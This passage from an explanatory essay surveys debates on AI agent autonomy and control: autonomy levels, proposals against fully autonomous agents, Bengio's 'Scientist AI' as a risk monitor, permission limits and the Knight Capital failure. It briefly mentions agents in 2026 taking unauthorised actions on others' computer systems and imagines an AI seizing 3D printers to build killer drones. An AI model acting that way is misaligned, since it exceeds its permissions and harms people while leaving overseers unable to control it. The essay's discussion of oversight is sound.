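Feng and colleagues treat the choice among their five levels of autonomy as a design decision, since developers can make even a highly capable agent consult its user before every action. They recommend the lowest level for work where mistakes have serious consequences and users are experts, and for people who are still learning a skill. They also propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" describing how an agent behaves, for other developers and their agents to use.

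Capability doesn't force a developer to grant autonomy, as the dental example shows, but competition can push them to. A company whose agent asks permission 50 times an hour may lose customers to a competitor whose agent asks twice. The level of autonomy can also change without any change to the design. If someone approves every request without reading it, the agent is in effect unsupervised.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Margaret Mitchell and her co-authors at the AI company Hugging Face argue that the risks to people grow as users give up more control, and that developers should not build agents that can run their own code without preset limits. That would still allow many useful agents. It would also require developers to agree on where the limit lies, and coding agents already write and run code that nobody has read.

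Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and his colleagues would remove an AI's lasting goals as well as its power to act. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" with two parts: a model of the world that generates theories to explain the data, and a second part that uses these theories to answer questions. Both would account for uncertainty. The system would be designed to explain what people do and say, rather than to imitate or please them. If an engineer asked whether a bridge would hold, it would give the probability of a collapse, whereas a chatbot might give the answer its raters would have liked.

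This would deal with aims that enter through imitation, because the system would describe the dishonest salesman without continuing his work. But someone could still build an agent around the system. A business could ask it how likely each of 50 draft emails was to get an invoice paid, have a program send the best one, and repeat the process every day until the money arrived. Bengio and colleagues also suggest using a Scientist AI to supervise agents and block any action whose estimated risk of harm is too high. People could then keep the benefits of agents, but would depend on those estimates being right.

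Companies have been moving towards agents. Feng and colleagues mention OpenAI's Operator, Google's Deep Research and Cognition's coding agent Devin as early products. Google still offers the kind of route planner that Karnofsky used as his example of a tool, but its parent company also owns Waymo, whose robotaxis give hundreds of thousands of rides a week. Branwen says people want to get to their destination without driving, rather than receive good advice about the route.

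Users also give agents more autonomy as they gain experience. In Anthropic's study, experienced users of Claude Code seemed to be moving from approving each step to monitoring the agent. This is close to what Drexler expected and to what Maes wanted in 1997. Whether monitoring is enough depends on how much damage an agent can do before somebody notices.

### Is the danger in the device?

If developers keep turning tools into agents, people could try to control the equipment instead of the software. In the same 2014 essay that discusses translators, Lanier argues that the equipment was the real danger all along. He imagines cheap drones that anyone can make on a 3D printer and that fly around killing people. Teenagers or terrorists might send them out, or an AI system might take over the printers and do the same, and Lanier thinks it makes little difference which. In his view, the harm comes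 from the "actuator", the part that acts on the physical world, and society has to stop such drones from spreading whoever or whatever controls them. He thinks people in technology worry about autonomous algorithms partly to avoid this uncomfortable political problem.

He is right that the victims wouldn't care who sent the drone, and that getting rid of the drones would solve both problems. The same approach works for software agents. Someone who worries about what an agent might do to a database can give it permission to read the data but not delete anything, and this works whatever the agent's goal is.

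But many actuators are ordinary things that people can't do without. Knight Capital's faulty software did its damage through a stock market connection that the firm needed every day. The algorithm's speed let the software make millions of trading decisions in 45 minutes. A person entering one order every ten seconds would have placed 270 orders in that time. Branwen points out that no profitable firm in high-speed trading could afford to put many people in the loop, and with so few people involved, it is hard to find a fault before the losses mount.

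How people can stop the harm also depends on who or what is in control. Police can arrest the teenagers, and the threat of prison may deter others. Prison can't deter a program, but its operators may be able to shut down all its copies at once. Lanier added that no algorithm of the time was good enough to run such a drone campaign, so he was partly judging the technology of 2014. The agents that took unauthorised actions on other people's computer systems in 2026 needed only a network connection. Governments can restrict killer drones, but they can't ban connections to the internet or the stock market, so they have to control the software that uses those connections, for example by limiting how many orders a program may place before a person looks at them.
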